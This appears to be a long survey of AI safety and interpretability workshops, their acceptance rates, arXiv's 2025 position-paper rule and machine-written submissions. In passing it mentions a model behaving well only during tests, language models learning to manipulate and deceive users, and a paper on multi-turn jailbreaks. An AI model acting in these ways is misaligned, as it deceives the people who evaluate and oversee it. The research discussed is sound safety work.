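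*Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, by Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans, is the clearest example at SoLaR of an early version of a later paper. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, for example that it is a language model and that somebody is testing it. A model with this knowledge could behave well only during tests. The workshop version had two groups of questions, one on what a model can influence and one on which stage of its development a given text comes from. In 2024 a larger team published a version with seven groups of tasks and over 13,000 questions in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which has its own review process but shares the main track's proceedings. Most of the work came after the workshop paper, so advice at the poster could have affected it, although there is no record that it did.

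These five papers were chosen from the sixty because they are well known, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of promotion. They show that by 2023 alignment papers were going to a conference as submissions in September and to a workshop as posters in December, as robustness papers had the year before.

### Whether safety and ethics researchers came together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the best available measurement of the gap that SoLaR was meant to close, based on who writes papers with whom.

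The study began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues: four general AI conferences (including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), five language-processing venues, and three venues specialising in ethics or security. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms narrowed these to 11,831. A language model then screened the titles and abstracts for papers mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

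Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed one. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, and only 609 papers were mixed. They scored authors in the same way, dropped those with a single paper, and drew a network linking people who had written together.

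Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, compared with the near 50% expected if two groups of about equal size worked together at random. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors.

These percentages leave out or hide the mixed authors, who were just over half of the network (2,328 of 4,564 people) and are the people who would connect the two fields. The percentages imply that for every 100 links between two safety authors, there were about 36 between a safety and an ethics author and 77 between two ethics authors. The 177 links within a field are then 83% of the total, which leaves no room for links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each of them to one field.

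The opposite error is also possible, since some authors may count as mixed only because the search terms overlap. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, so a purely technical paper could match both.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the 1% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals. But when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same people, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, which would be true whatever the two fields were.

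The results for their measure of distance are also mixed. The table shows the share of pairs connected by a chain of at most three, five or seven co-authorships.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Random labels would have connected 21.5% of the mixed pairs at five steps, so the gap between the fields is real. But at five and seven steps, an ethics author was more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Ethics researchers therefore look more like a scattered group with few links of any kind than a closed one.

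Roytburg and Miller did not set out to test whether SoLaR made a difference, and their data can't show it. They included workshops only if the papers appeared in proceedings, which leaves out SoLaR's non-archival papers. They also pooled all six years into one network, so they give no separate figures for before and after December 2023. Their data stop too early for much of an effect to appear, since two people who met at the first SoLaR would have needed to start a project, finish it and get it through review, and the NeurIPS and ICML papers of 2025 are missing. Finally, they measured contact by co-authorship, which would not capture a safety researcher changing an experiment after hearing Raji speak.

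Even a rise in joint papers among SoLaR's authors would be hard to interpret, since people who choose such a workshop are already more open to the other field. A fairer test, which only the organisers have the records to run, would compare authors whose papers SoLaR narrowly accepted with those whose papers it narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group later wrote with someone from the other field.

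Roytburg and Miller recommended joint workshops and "mixed review panels" in which both communities judge the same papers. SoLaR had by then run joint workshops for two years, but its separate tracks were a move away from mixed panels.

### A four-day review in 2025

After SoLaR left for COLM, NeurIPS 2025 had another workshop with much the same scope, Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, in Mexico City on 30 November. Bengio and Diyi Yang, who had both appeared at SoLaR, gave keynotes. Its advisers included Choi and Dawn Song, who had helped to organise the 2022 safety workshop.

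ResponsibleFM (2025) lists a paper deadline of 3 November and a decision date of 7 November, an unusually short gap. Other workshops at the same conference allowed several weeks. BrainBodyFM's *Call for Papers & Demos* (2025) set a deadline of 22 August, and NeurReps' *Call for Papers NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Symmetry, Geometry and Neural Representations* (2025) set one of 29 August, both with decisions due on 22 September.

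The workshop's website lists only one call, and no earlier round is known. The organisers could have replaced earlier dates with later ones, so November may not have been the first chance to submit. If it was, reviewers had four days for every paper, and papers could be up to nine pages long, as in the main track. Reviewers can't check a proof or question an experiment very thoroughly in that time, though they can tell whether a paper is on topic and competently done.

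The late date also made substitution easy. NeurIPS had announced its main-track decisions in September, so an author with a rejected nine-page paper could send it to this workshop without shortening it and still present it at NeurIPS that year. Authors who had submitted a paper to ICLR in September could also submit it to the workshop. Outsiders cannot tell how many authors did either, because the workshop published only accepted papers and kept its reviews private.

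## The mechanistic interpretability workshops, 2024 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) tied this aim to concrete goals in science and engineering. Safety researchers took it up because inspecting a model's internal workings could reveal that it deceives people, even if it passes every test of its behaviour.

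ICLR accepted *Interpretability in the Wild*, a mechanistic interpretability paper, to its main track in 2023. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met in Vienna on 27 July 2024, during ICML. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), it was the first academic workshop on the subject and a "lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". Researchers who study language models already had BlackboxNLP, a broader interpretability workshop that reached its ninth edition in 2026. This order of events weakens the absorption claim, because main-track reviewers had shown that they would accept mechanistic interpretability papers before the Vienna workshop gave those papers another venue.

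### Vienna, 2024

The organisers of the 2024 workshop received 143 submissions and accepted 93, or 65%. On the workshop's website, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), they said they wanted to bring together industrial and academic researchers, who were working in separate circles with slightly different notation and terminology. They invited papers of up to four or eight pages, as well as software, datasets, tutorials, negative results and position pieces. Unlike the 2022 safety workshop, this one set aside an hour for talks on accepted papers and two half-hours for shorter "spotlight" presentations.

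The organisers also raised a common criticism of their own field, that it explains hand-picked toy tasks. They asked for cases where mechanistic methods win a "fair fight" against simpler ones, for example by preventing jailbreaks better than ordinary further training.

Five papers won prizes or honourable mentions, and four of them later appeared in a main track under the same titles.

| Paper | Prize | Main track |
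|---|---|---|
| The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models | First | ICLR 2025 |
| InversionView | Second | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs | Third | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models | Honourable mention | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects | Honourable mention | None found |

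The NeurIPS deadline that year was 22 May, a week before the workshop's, so the three NeurIPS papers were already under review by then. Only the first-prize paper went to a conference whose deadline fell after the Vienna meeting, and a full preprint of it was online by early June. Prizewinners are the papers most likely to succeed elsewhere, so they can't represent the other 88. But the three NeurIPS papers, like the 2022 posters that ICLR accepted, went to the conference before the workshop.

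The third-prize paper, by Claudia Shi and colleagues, tested six circuits that earlier researchers had described against three requirements. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour when it runs alone, contain the parts that the behaviour depends on, and have no superfluous parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand did well. Circuits discovered in ordinary trained models, on which the field had built much of its reputation, met the requirements to varying degrees.

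### NeurIPS, 2025

The second workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, received 320 submissions, more than double the number for the first. It drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The organisers again offered short and long formats, now four and nine pages. They also welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025).

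In their *Reminder* (2025), sent the day before the deadline, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop said they welcomed inconclusive work if it documented its weaknesses, but warned that papers which "downplay or omit significant limitations will not be accepted". ICLR had made a similar demand of the *Interpretability in the Wild* team, but only after accepting the paper.

The same message invited rigorous replications, critiques and teaching materials. Such work has a harder time in a main track, whatever its subject, because reviewers there score originality. If the workshop accepted anything that conferences would not, it was most likely work of this kind, because of the type of contribution rather than any hostility to interpretability.

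### Seoul, 2026

The third workshop, at ICML in July 2026, received 801 submissions. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno had planned the programme around a dispute between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Roughly, ambitious researchers hope to reverse-engineer a network thoroughly, while pragmatic ones will settle for partial knowledge of its internals if it helps with a practical task. The organisers still gave safety as a reason for the field, writing on the workshop's front page that a lack of understanding makes tasks such as detecting deceptive behaviour difficult (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026).

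Only part of the growth in submissions came from more people doing careful research. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The organisers ran every submission through an AI-text detector and checked bibliographies for invented references. They read the flagged papers and rejected 59 without peer review for nonsensical abstracts or egregious fabrications. Many heavily AI-written papers still reached reviewers.

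### How selective was the 2026 workshop?

One organiser said the workshop accepted just under 200 of about 800 submissions, or roughly 25%. One participant remembered a notification listing the acceptance rate as 44%.

Both may be right. The workshop in Seoul had room for roughly 200 posters, and the organisers accepted additional papers as virtual posters to avoid rejecting good ones for lack of space. A rate of 44% would mean about 350 acceptances, some 150 of them virtual. The organisers' figures confirm the number of submissions, the approximate number of places in the room and the existence of the virtual tier, but not the total number of acceptances. The 44% is therefore plausible but rests on one person's recollection.

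The main-track figures need a correction too. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 24,661 submissions and 6,552 accepted papers (26.6%). Sokolov and Kogan counted 6,352, exactly 200 fewer, which looks like a one-digit error. David Bellamy's *icml 2026* dataset on Hugging Face, compiled from the conference's website and OpenReview, lists 6,341, which supports the lower number, although withdrawn papers could explain some of the difference.

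| What is counted | Accepted | Submitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop 2024, all papers | 93 | 143 | 65% |
| Workshop 2026, places in the room | Just under 200 | 801 | About 25% |
| Workshop 2026, as the participant recalled | About 350 (implied) | 801 | 44% |
| ICML 2026 main track, fact sheet | 6,552 | 24,661 | 26.6% |
| ICML 2026 main track, Sokolov and Kogan | 6,352 | 24,661 | 25.8% |

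The 25% acceptance rate depended on the size of the room, so it does not show that the workshop had become as selective as ICML itself. With space for 400 posters, the organisers could have reported a much higher rate for the same papers and the same reviews. The 44% figure, if accurate, is a better measure of how many submissions met their standard.

The workshop's standard also differed from ICML's. The workshop welcomed work at any stage, and its reviewers and organisers had five weeks from the deadline to the decisions. The 2024 organisers' published criteria were novelty, technical strength and relevance to the workshop, and reviewers weren't expected to read appendices. A four-page paper with a promising result could meet those criteria but have no chance in the main track.

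The two sets of submissions also differed. Some of the workshop's came from authors whose papers ICML had already accepted. If there were 100 of these and the workshop accepted them all, the other 700 submissions would have competed for about 100 places, an acceptance rate of 14%. But leaving out the 59 papers that the organisers rejected without review raises the overall rate from 25% to 27%. Without a breakdown of the submissions, an outsider can't tell whether an ordinary unpublished paper's chance of acceptance at the workshop was above or below 25%.

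The interpretability workshop at ICML 2026 was well above average in size, even counting only the posters in the room. Hugging Face lists 4,943 papers from 43 of the conference's 44 workshops, an average of 115 each.

### Papers that already had a home

In 2024 the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop let authors submit work under review elsewhere, but refused any paper that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In their call for the 2026 workshop in Seoul, the organisers welcomed papers accepted at ICML's main conference and still welcomed work under review elsewhere, including at NeurIPS.

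Under the 2024 rule, the workshop accepted only work that had not yet been accepted anywhere with proceedings. A paper could be presented there before or instead of going to a conference. Admitting ICML papers made the workshop more of an annual meeting for the field. This is useful at a conference with over six thousand main-track papers spread across several days, where a specialist can easily miss the twenty that matter most. At the workshop, the specialist can find those papers in one room, alongside unfinished work by people who would like to talk to the papers' authors.

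When places in the room are scarce, authors with nothing else to present can lose theirs to a paper that already has a poster in the main hall. They get a virtual poster instead and miss most of the conversations they would have had in person. For a doctoral student who went to Vienna in 2024 with an early result, those conversations were probably worth more than the acceptance itself.

The change also affects how to count promotions from workshop to main track. A Vienna workshop paper that later appeared in a main track must have been accepted there after it was submitted to the workshop. This doesn't hold for Seoul, where any workshop paper that is also in the 2026 ICML proceedings was presented at both the conference and the workshop that week. Such papers aren't evidence that the workshop helped them get into the main track.

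The host conference also affects which papers a workshop can accept. If the third edition had met at NeurIPS in December 2026, the organisers would have had to reject such papers, because NeurIPS bars its workshops from accepting work from its own main programme.

### A conference of its own

The crowding in Seoul led to an argument over whether the field needed its own conference instead of a one-day workshop. The growth in submissions is a reasonable argument for one. Submissions more than doubled at each edition, and the 801 in 2026 exceed the 490 that ICLR received for its conference track in 2017, its fifth year. A conference could last more than a day and publish the papers in proceedings. The organisers would also no longer have to win a place on another conference's programme each time.

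Some of that growth, though, consists of papers that no conference would accept. A new conference would also lack standing at first. Publishing there would not qualify an author to review for ICLR, for instance, until ICLR added it to its list of venues. Publishing a paper in its proceedings, as in SafeAI's, would rule out submitting the same paper to NeurIPS. A student with a strong result would have to choose between specialists who understand it and a venue that employers recognise.

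Another objection, which seems to me the most serious for safety, is that a separate conference would draw mostly people who already care about the subject. Much of the value of a workshop at ICML is that people who work on other things walk in.

The competing proposal was to hold several narrower workshops. Each could recruit reviewers who know its part of the field, and together they could fit more posters than a single workshop. But each would have to compete for a slot, and ICML accepted only 44 of 247 workshop proposals in 2026. Splitting the field by topic could also work against the Vienna organisers' aim of getting separate groups to talk in the same terms.

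Other arrangements already exist. BlackboxNLP takes both archival and non-archival papers, so authors can either publish there or stay free to submit elsewhere. Boston University hosted a regional meeting in August 2026 (Boston University, *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, 2026). A regional meeting doesn't need a slot at a large conference, but it can't draw in people who are attending the conference for other reasons.

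### Is ICLR a precedent?

Supporters of a separate conference cite deep learning as a precedent. They say its researchers met at a NeurIPS workshop until the subject grew too large, and then founded ICLR.

ICLR is a partial precedent for a separate interpretability conference. Researchers in a young field started it, and it gained the standing that an interpretability conference would lack at first. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the leading figures in deep learning, founded ICLR in 2012, according to the encyclopaedia entry *International Conference on Learning Representations*. RankDBLP lists them as editors of the proceedings of the first meeting, held in Scottsdale, Arizona, on 2–4 May 2013.

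The NIPS deep learning workshop did not become ICLR, and it continued to meet after ICLR began. DeepMind presented its first Atari-playing network there in December 2013, seven months after the first ICLR in Scottsdale. In its first call, ICLR named an older meeting, the Snowbird Learning Workshop, which was not part of NIPS. This history offers little support for the idea that a crowded workshop naturally becomes a conference, and if anything suggests that a field can have both.

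ICLR was also broader than the comparison implies. Its first proceedings include a method for drawing maps of complicated data and another for splitting large tables of numbers into simpler parts, neither of which needs a deep network. The founders were also trying out a form of open peer review based on models LeCun had proposed. ICLR therefore gave authors outside deep learning a reason to come. A conference on mechanistic interpretability would have a narrower subject, and its supporters would need to say what it would offer besides room for more papers.

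### The interpretability workshops at NeurIPS 2026

None of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS accepted for December 2026 is called Mechanistic Interpretability, but four have "interpretation" or "interpretability" in their titles. For that year, at least, the field has several narrower workshops instead of a general one. This change did not result from an agreement within the field, since NeurIPS judges each proposal separately. NeurIPS (2025) had already listed a workshop joining interpretability with cognitive science alongside the general one.

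| Workshop | Place | Dates of the workshop programme |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability as a Science: Toward Rigorous Foundations for Understanding LLMs | Sydney | 11–12 December |
| Interpreting Agent Behavior | Sydney | 11–12 December |
| XAI4Science: Knowledge Discovery and Trust through Interpretable Foundation Models | Sydney | 11–12 December |
| Interpretability for Discovery: Understanding and Discovering Novel Knowledge in AI Models | Atlanta | 12–13 December |

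Judging by the titles, the first is closest to the old workshop, and its emphasis on rigour reflects the Vienna organisers' doubts about toy tasks. The second concerns how AI agents act and how people understand them. The other two are mainly about learning new things from models, for instance in the sciences, rather than checking whether a model is safe. These two meet in Sydney and Atlanta, and a researcher who wants to attend both will have to fly between them overnight.

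## arXiv's 2025 rule and what a workshop acceptance counts for

Workshops at the large machine learning conferences publish no proceedings, so authors who want their workshop papers read afterwards often post them on arXiv. Since 31 October 2025, under a rule announced in *Attention Authors*, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles (which survey existing work) and position papers (which argue for a view) only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. Acceptance at a workshop does not meet this requirement.

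### What the rule requires

Authors must send proof of peer review with the paper, and 404 Media quoted arXiv's warning that it would probably reject submissions without it. arXiv says workshop review "generally does not meet the same standard of rigor of traditional peer review", as quoted by a commenter in a Hacker News discussion that dw64 (2025) started.

arXiv gave the volume of submissions as its reason. Its computer science moderators, who are volunteers, were receiving hundreds of review articles a month. Many of these were little more than annotated bibliographies, which language models had made easy to produce. arXiv also denied that this was a new policy. Review articles and position papers had never been on its list of accepted content, and moderators had let some in at their discretion, usually when the subject was of academic interest and they knew the author. Elazar and Antoniak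 disagreed in a study of the rule, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), and called it a change in practice, whatever its official status.

Ordinary research papers still need no prior acceptance under the rule. The Decoder reported that this includes research on the social impact of technology. Some early accounts made the rule sound broader than it is. 404 Media corrected an article that seemed to say arXiv had stopped taking computer science papers still under review. On a forum about peer review, root's post *Pre-prints without peer review* described a possible shift towards papers that journals had already accepted.

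### Which safety papers it affects

Most of the safety papers described so far report experiments or proofs, so the rule would not have affected them. Of the five alignment papers at Safe ML in 2019, it would probably have affected only one, Clark and Hadfield's proposal that private firms should compete to regulate AI developers. That paper argues for a policy, and only a workshop had accepted it.

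Surveys and lists of open problems are harder to classify. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which gave the 2022 workshop its four areas, reviews earlier work and argues for a set of priorities, so a moderator could reasonably call it a review, a position paper or both. Research agendas also face an older obstacle, since arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists proposals for future research and opinion pieces among the things it typically turns down in any subject. The same list includes "very short work", which could be a problem for a two-page workshop abstract, although arXiv gives no minimum length.

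Someone at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that the first filter uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator makes the final decision on the papers it flags. The filter could therefore flag an alignment paper that proves a theorem if most of the abstract is an argument that a risk deserves attention.

To find out who the rule would affect, Elazar and Antoniak used a language model to identify reviews, surveys and position papers among about 138,000 computer science papers from 2020 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts.

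| arXiv subject area | Reviews, surveys and position papers |
|---|---|
| Computers and Society | 49.2% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% |
| Cryptography and Security | 15.2% |
| Computation and Language | 9.4% |
| Machine Learning | 5.7% |
| Computer Vision | 2.4% |

Alignment and interpretability experiments mostly appear under Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence or Computation and Language. Papers on AI governance and ethics often go under Computers and Society, where about half of all papers are of the types that now need peer review. Elazar and Antoniak warned that this area could shrink by half. Half is an upper limit, because their count seems to include reviews that a journal or conference had accepted, which arXiv still allows. They also found that these types made up 59.7% of a topic called "Safety Research", but that label comes from OpenAlex, a general catalogue of academic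 work, and doesn't refer specifically to AI safety.

Workshops that invited arguments as well as experiments stand to lose the most from the rule. SoLaR had a separate track for philosophy, law and policy, and the Vienna interpretability workshop asked for position pieces. Before the rule, a researcher could present such a paper at the workshop and hope that arXiv's moderators would also accept it. Now the researcher has to get it into a journal or conference before arXiv will take it, perhaps through the position-paper tracks that some machine learning conferences have opened.

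Other repositories will take the paper sooner. The Stanford Digital Repository advertised itself to the university's computer scientists as a place to get these papers a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. Only Stanford authors can use it, but root also suggested SSRN and Zenodo, which are open to more authors. An author who goes elsewhere mainly loses arXiv's audience.

### The dispute over workshop review

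The commenter who quoted arXiv's sentence on workshops thought it was backwards, but gave no figures. In their experience, reviews are now usually much better at specialised workshops, where experts in a small area run the process, than at large conferences.

There is a case for giving weight to a workshop acceptance. A main track with over 20,000 submissions has to recruit reviewers wherever it can, while the organisers of a small workshop can ask people they know to be competent. Safe ML's reviewers apparently included some of the best-known alignment researchers of the time. Main-track decisions are also less reliable than their reputation suggests. In 2021, NeurIPS had two groups of reviewers judge the same papers separately. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the results as a benchmark in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. By their figures, one group rejected 52% of the papers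 that the other would have accepted.

But disagreement between conference reviewers doesn't show that workshop reviewers do better, since nobody appears to have run the same experiment at a safety workshop. Conference reviewers also have more time and can question authors. ICLR's reviewers made the *Interpretability in the Wild* team correct its description of the task. Workshops also vary a great deal. ResponsibleFM, at NeurIPS 2025, listed only four days between its deadline and its decisions. If any workshop acceptance qualified, someone with a weak survey could look for the most lenient workshop, and arXiv's moderators would have to know how hundreds of workshops review papers.

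The commenter pointed out that the same worry applies to journals, referring to fraud in journals and conference proceedings. Some journals will publish almost anything for a fee. arXiv can still refuse a paper published in one, but then moderators must again judge papers individually, which the rule was supposed to reduce.

One person whom root quoted thought that acceptance at a workshop should be enough for a preprint server, whatever a journal might require. This objection is more persuasive than an argument about whose reviewers are better. A preprint server exists to distribute work before full peer review, and arXiv doesn't require any peer review for experimental papers. A position paper that three specialists have read at a workshop has already had more scrutiny than that. arXiv's best answer is the practical one that accepting workshops' decisions would do little to reduce the flood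 of submissions. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose own workshop submissions are discussed below, put typical acceptance rates at such workshops at 60–70%.

The rule may not reduce the number of machine-written papers by much. Elazar and Antoniak ran a commercial detector of machine-written text on a sample of abstracts. In 2025 it flagged 43.3% of computer science reviews and position papers, against 23.3% of other papers. But because there are far more papers of other kinds, they estimated that these accounted for 26,801 of the year's machine-written papers, nearly six times the 4,783 reviews and position papers. Both totals are probably too high, because when they ran the detector on the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them again. Many authors may have used a language model for the abstract and written the rest themselves.

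A year later, arXiv restricted all submitters. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 in September 2024. From 1 October, each submitter could submit only two new papers a month and have no more than three active at a time. Avasthi (2026), a critic of both measures, noted that rejected papers count towards the limit. A researcher who submits a position paper with only a workshop acceptance risks losing half of that month's allowance. Avasthi's broader complaint was that arXiv had made the amount of science entering the record depend on how many hours its volunteers can spare.

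### Machine-written papers at an ICLR workshop

Seven months before arXiv's announcement, Sakana AI reported that it had tested workshop review directly by submitting three papers written entirely by its system, The AI Scientist, to the ICLR 2025 workshop *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*. *Certified defences hurt generalisation* had appeared in the same workshop series in 2022.

The system is a chain of language models. Given the workshop's general theme, it proposed research ideas and searched the literature to discard those too similar to existing work. It then wrote and ran code for the experiments, trying many variants and continuing from the most promising. Finally, it made the charts, wrote the paper and reviewed its own draft. People chose the best outputs at each stage and picked the three papers to submit, but didn't edit them.

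ICLR's leadership and the workshop organisers had agreed to the test. The workshop's reviewers judged 43 papers, knowing that some were machine-written but not which. One of the three machine-written papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 meant a weak accept. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining things they have learned separately, which suited a workshop on negative results. The other two machine-written papers did not reach the acceptance threshold.

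Sakana AI withdrew the successful paper after the reviews, as it had promised in advance, so the organisers never made a final decision on it. Lu and colleagues reported that the organisers thought they would very probably have accepted it. The title of the company's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), overstates this result, since the workshop did not publish the paper. Like AE Studio after its prize in 2022, the company had commercial reasons to present a workshop's verdict as favourably as possible.

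Sakana AI was more careful in the text itself, explaining that workshop papers usually present preliminary findings and are less refined than conference papers, and that many conference papers start out at workshops. Its researchers also reviewed the three papers as if for ICLR's main track and decided that none was good enough. One mistake they found was a citation that credited a well-known type of neural network to Goodfellow in 2016 instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. Lu and colleagues gave the acceptance rates as 70% for the workshop and 32% for that year's main track.

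The 70% acceptance rate makes the result look more modest, because a paper only had to rank above roughly the bottom 30% of submissions to get into this workshop. Two of the three machine-written papers were rejected, even after people had selected them. Three papers are too few to show much about the system's average quality, and they are a poor guide to what such systems can do now, because Lu and colleagues found that the papers improved steadily with each newer language model.

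In May 2025 the start-up Intology announced that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading venue for language research, had accepted a paper written largely by its AI system, Zochi. The paper is about getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. People helped with matters such as figures and citation formatting. An earlier version had appeared at an ICLR workshop that spring, so the paper went from a workshop to a main conference, as many human-written papers do.

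Neither case gives much support to arXiv's position on workshops. The Sakana AI paper shows that a workshop acceptance no longer proves that a person did the work, but the Zochi paper shows the same about a conference acceptance, which arXiv does recognise. Both papers were also experimental, and the 2025 rule doesn't require peer review for experimental papers.

### Why short training projects end at workshops

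Many people enter safety research through programmes of about three months. One of the best known, MATS in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. On its summer 2024 page, MATS counts workshop acceptances among the cohort's notable results. It names one paper, on how language models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate and deceive people, that was accepted at NeurIPS workshops, and another, on having AI systems debate so that a judge can find the right answer, that won a best-paper award at ICML 2024.

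Neither paper is quite typical of ten weeks' research. ICML's deadline that year was at the beginning of February, months before the summer cohort started, so its members can't have done their work on the debate paper during the programme. MATS must have credited the cohort with earlier work by its members or by a previous cohort. The manipulation paper did better than the page suggests, because ICLR accepted it for the main track in 2025. Two selected highlights also don't show what share of the projects were accepted by a workshop, by a conference or by neither.

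A workshop is the natural first target for MATS participants because of the program's timing. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Someone who began on 1 June 2026 and worked for twelve weeks would have finished on 23 August, more than three months after the NeurIPS main-track deadline but six days before the suggested deadline for NeurIPS workshops. A four-page paper with one good experiment is a realistic goal for that period, whereas a conference paper usually needs more models, more comparisons and time to deal with problems.

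Workshops also give decisions quickly. NeurIPS required workshop decisions by 29 September, five weeks after the project was finished. A full paper sent to ICLR on 25 September would get its decision on 16 December. Many American doctoral programmes close their applications around the start or middle of December, so an applicant could list the workshop acceptance but could list the conference paper only as under review. Programmes that depend on donations have a similar reason to value early results.

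According to its page for summer 2025, MATS offers funded extensions of 6 to 12 months for people who want to take a project further, starting about two weeks after the main programme, and has recently accepted roughly 80% of applicants. That is enough time to turn a workshop paper into a conference paper. For those who leave after the summer for a job or a degree, the workshop version is more likely to be the last one, regardless of how main-track reviewers would have judged it.

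This complicates the absorption claim. Many papers in a workshop full of three-month projects never reached a main track, but their authors may have just run out of time. Anyone counting these papers as evidence that conferences turned away safety work would first have to exclude those whose authors had moved on.

### How universities count workshop papers

Universities and research institutes also publicise workshop papers, and some distinguish them from main-conference papers more clearly than others. UBC Computer Science (2026), at the University of British Columbia, announced 21 papers at ICLR 2026 and specified in the first line underneath that 9 were in the main conference and 12 in workshops. MCML (2026), an institute in Munich, reported 40 papers at the same conference, of which 33 were in the main track. Mila (2025), an AI institute in Quebec, reported more than 40 main-conference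 papers at ICML 2025 and almost 50 workshop papers.

Workshop papers made up more than half of the total at two of these institutions and less than a fifth at the third, though the totals may count some papers twice. All three reported the two numbers separately, which suggests they expected readers to care about the difference, even though one used the larger number in its headline.

In *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a post on his website, the researcher Stevinson reported presenting three papers at that year's interpretability workshop. Six weeks later, he announced in *Two papers accepted at ICLR 2026* (2026) that the main track had accepted two of them. ICLR's deadline had been in September, so the conference was already reviewing both papers when he presented them at the workshop in December. For those few weeks, the workshop acceptances were his best public evidence that other researchers thought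 well of the work.

### Careers and citations

ICLR's rule on qualified reviewers and arXiv's rule on position papers both give workshop papers no weight, but such rules have to be simple enough for an administrator to apply. They don't show how much a workshop paper helps somebody get a doctoral place or a job. An admissions committee can read the paper, and may care more about whether a student has finished a piece of research than about where the student presented it.

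Career records can't easily show how much a workshop acceptance helps an applicant either. If MATS participants with workshop papers got more doctoral offers than those without, they would probably also have had stronger projects and warmer letters from their mentors, and all of them would have had the programme's name on their applications. To isolate the effect of the acceptance, a researcher could show experienced admissions staff applications that differ only in whether a paper is listed as a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper.

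Citations are easier to count but hard to assign to a venue. In *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, Jagielski told his student that citing the conference version is always safe. If most people do that, once a workshop paper is later published at a conference, new citations go to the conference version, and the workshop version looks neglected even if readers first heard of the idea there. Citation databases often merge the versions into one entry, which hides the difference. A paper that stays at a workshop, such as *Ignore Previous Prompt*, keeps its citations, but many of its readers will have found it on arXiv.

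Jagielski nearly always prefers to read the arXiv version, because authors tend to keep it up to date and it has no page limit. He also warned that people generally read a paper only once. If an author posts a hurried version in time for a workshop, few readers may come back for the better one.

The 2025 rule offers a way to separate the effect of the workshop from that of the preprint. Until October 2025, position papers and experimental papers from the same workshop could both appear on arXiv. Since then, only the experimental papers can do so without further review. If citations to workshop position papers fall relative to experimental papers from the same workshops, arXiv was supplying much of their visibility, but if the gap stays about the same, the workshop and its OpenReview page were enough. The comparison would need a few years of citations and would have to account for the better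 position papers, which will still reach arXiv after journals or conferences accept them.

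## Safety papers in the main tracks, 2020 to 2026

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 34 safety papers in the main tracks of ten large conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Silva was studying whether safety research deals with racism against Black people, and concluded that it does not, since only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 mention race at all. The yearly counts are also the best available evidence on whether main tracks still keep safety work out.

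### How Silva identified safety papers

The ten conferences are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. Together they accepted 69,290 papers with usable abstracts. Silva left out workshop papers and papers from the tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

Silva used a language model to sort all the papers, by title and abstract, into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. Silva instructed the model to choose ethics or safety when the category was unclear, which produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. Silva then used a later version of the model to assess how central safety was to each candidate, and dropped the papers that mentioned safety only in passing.

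| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

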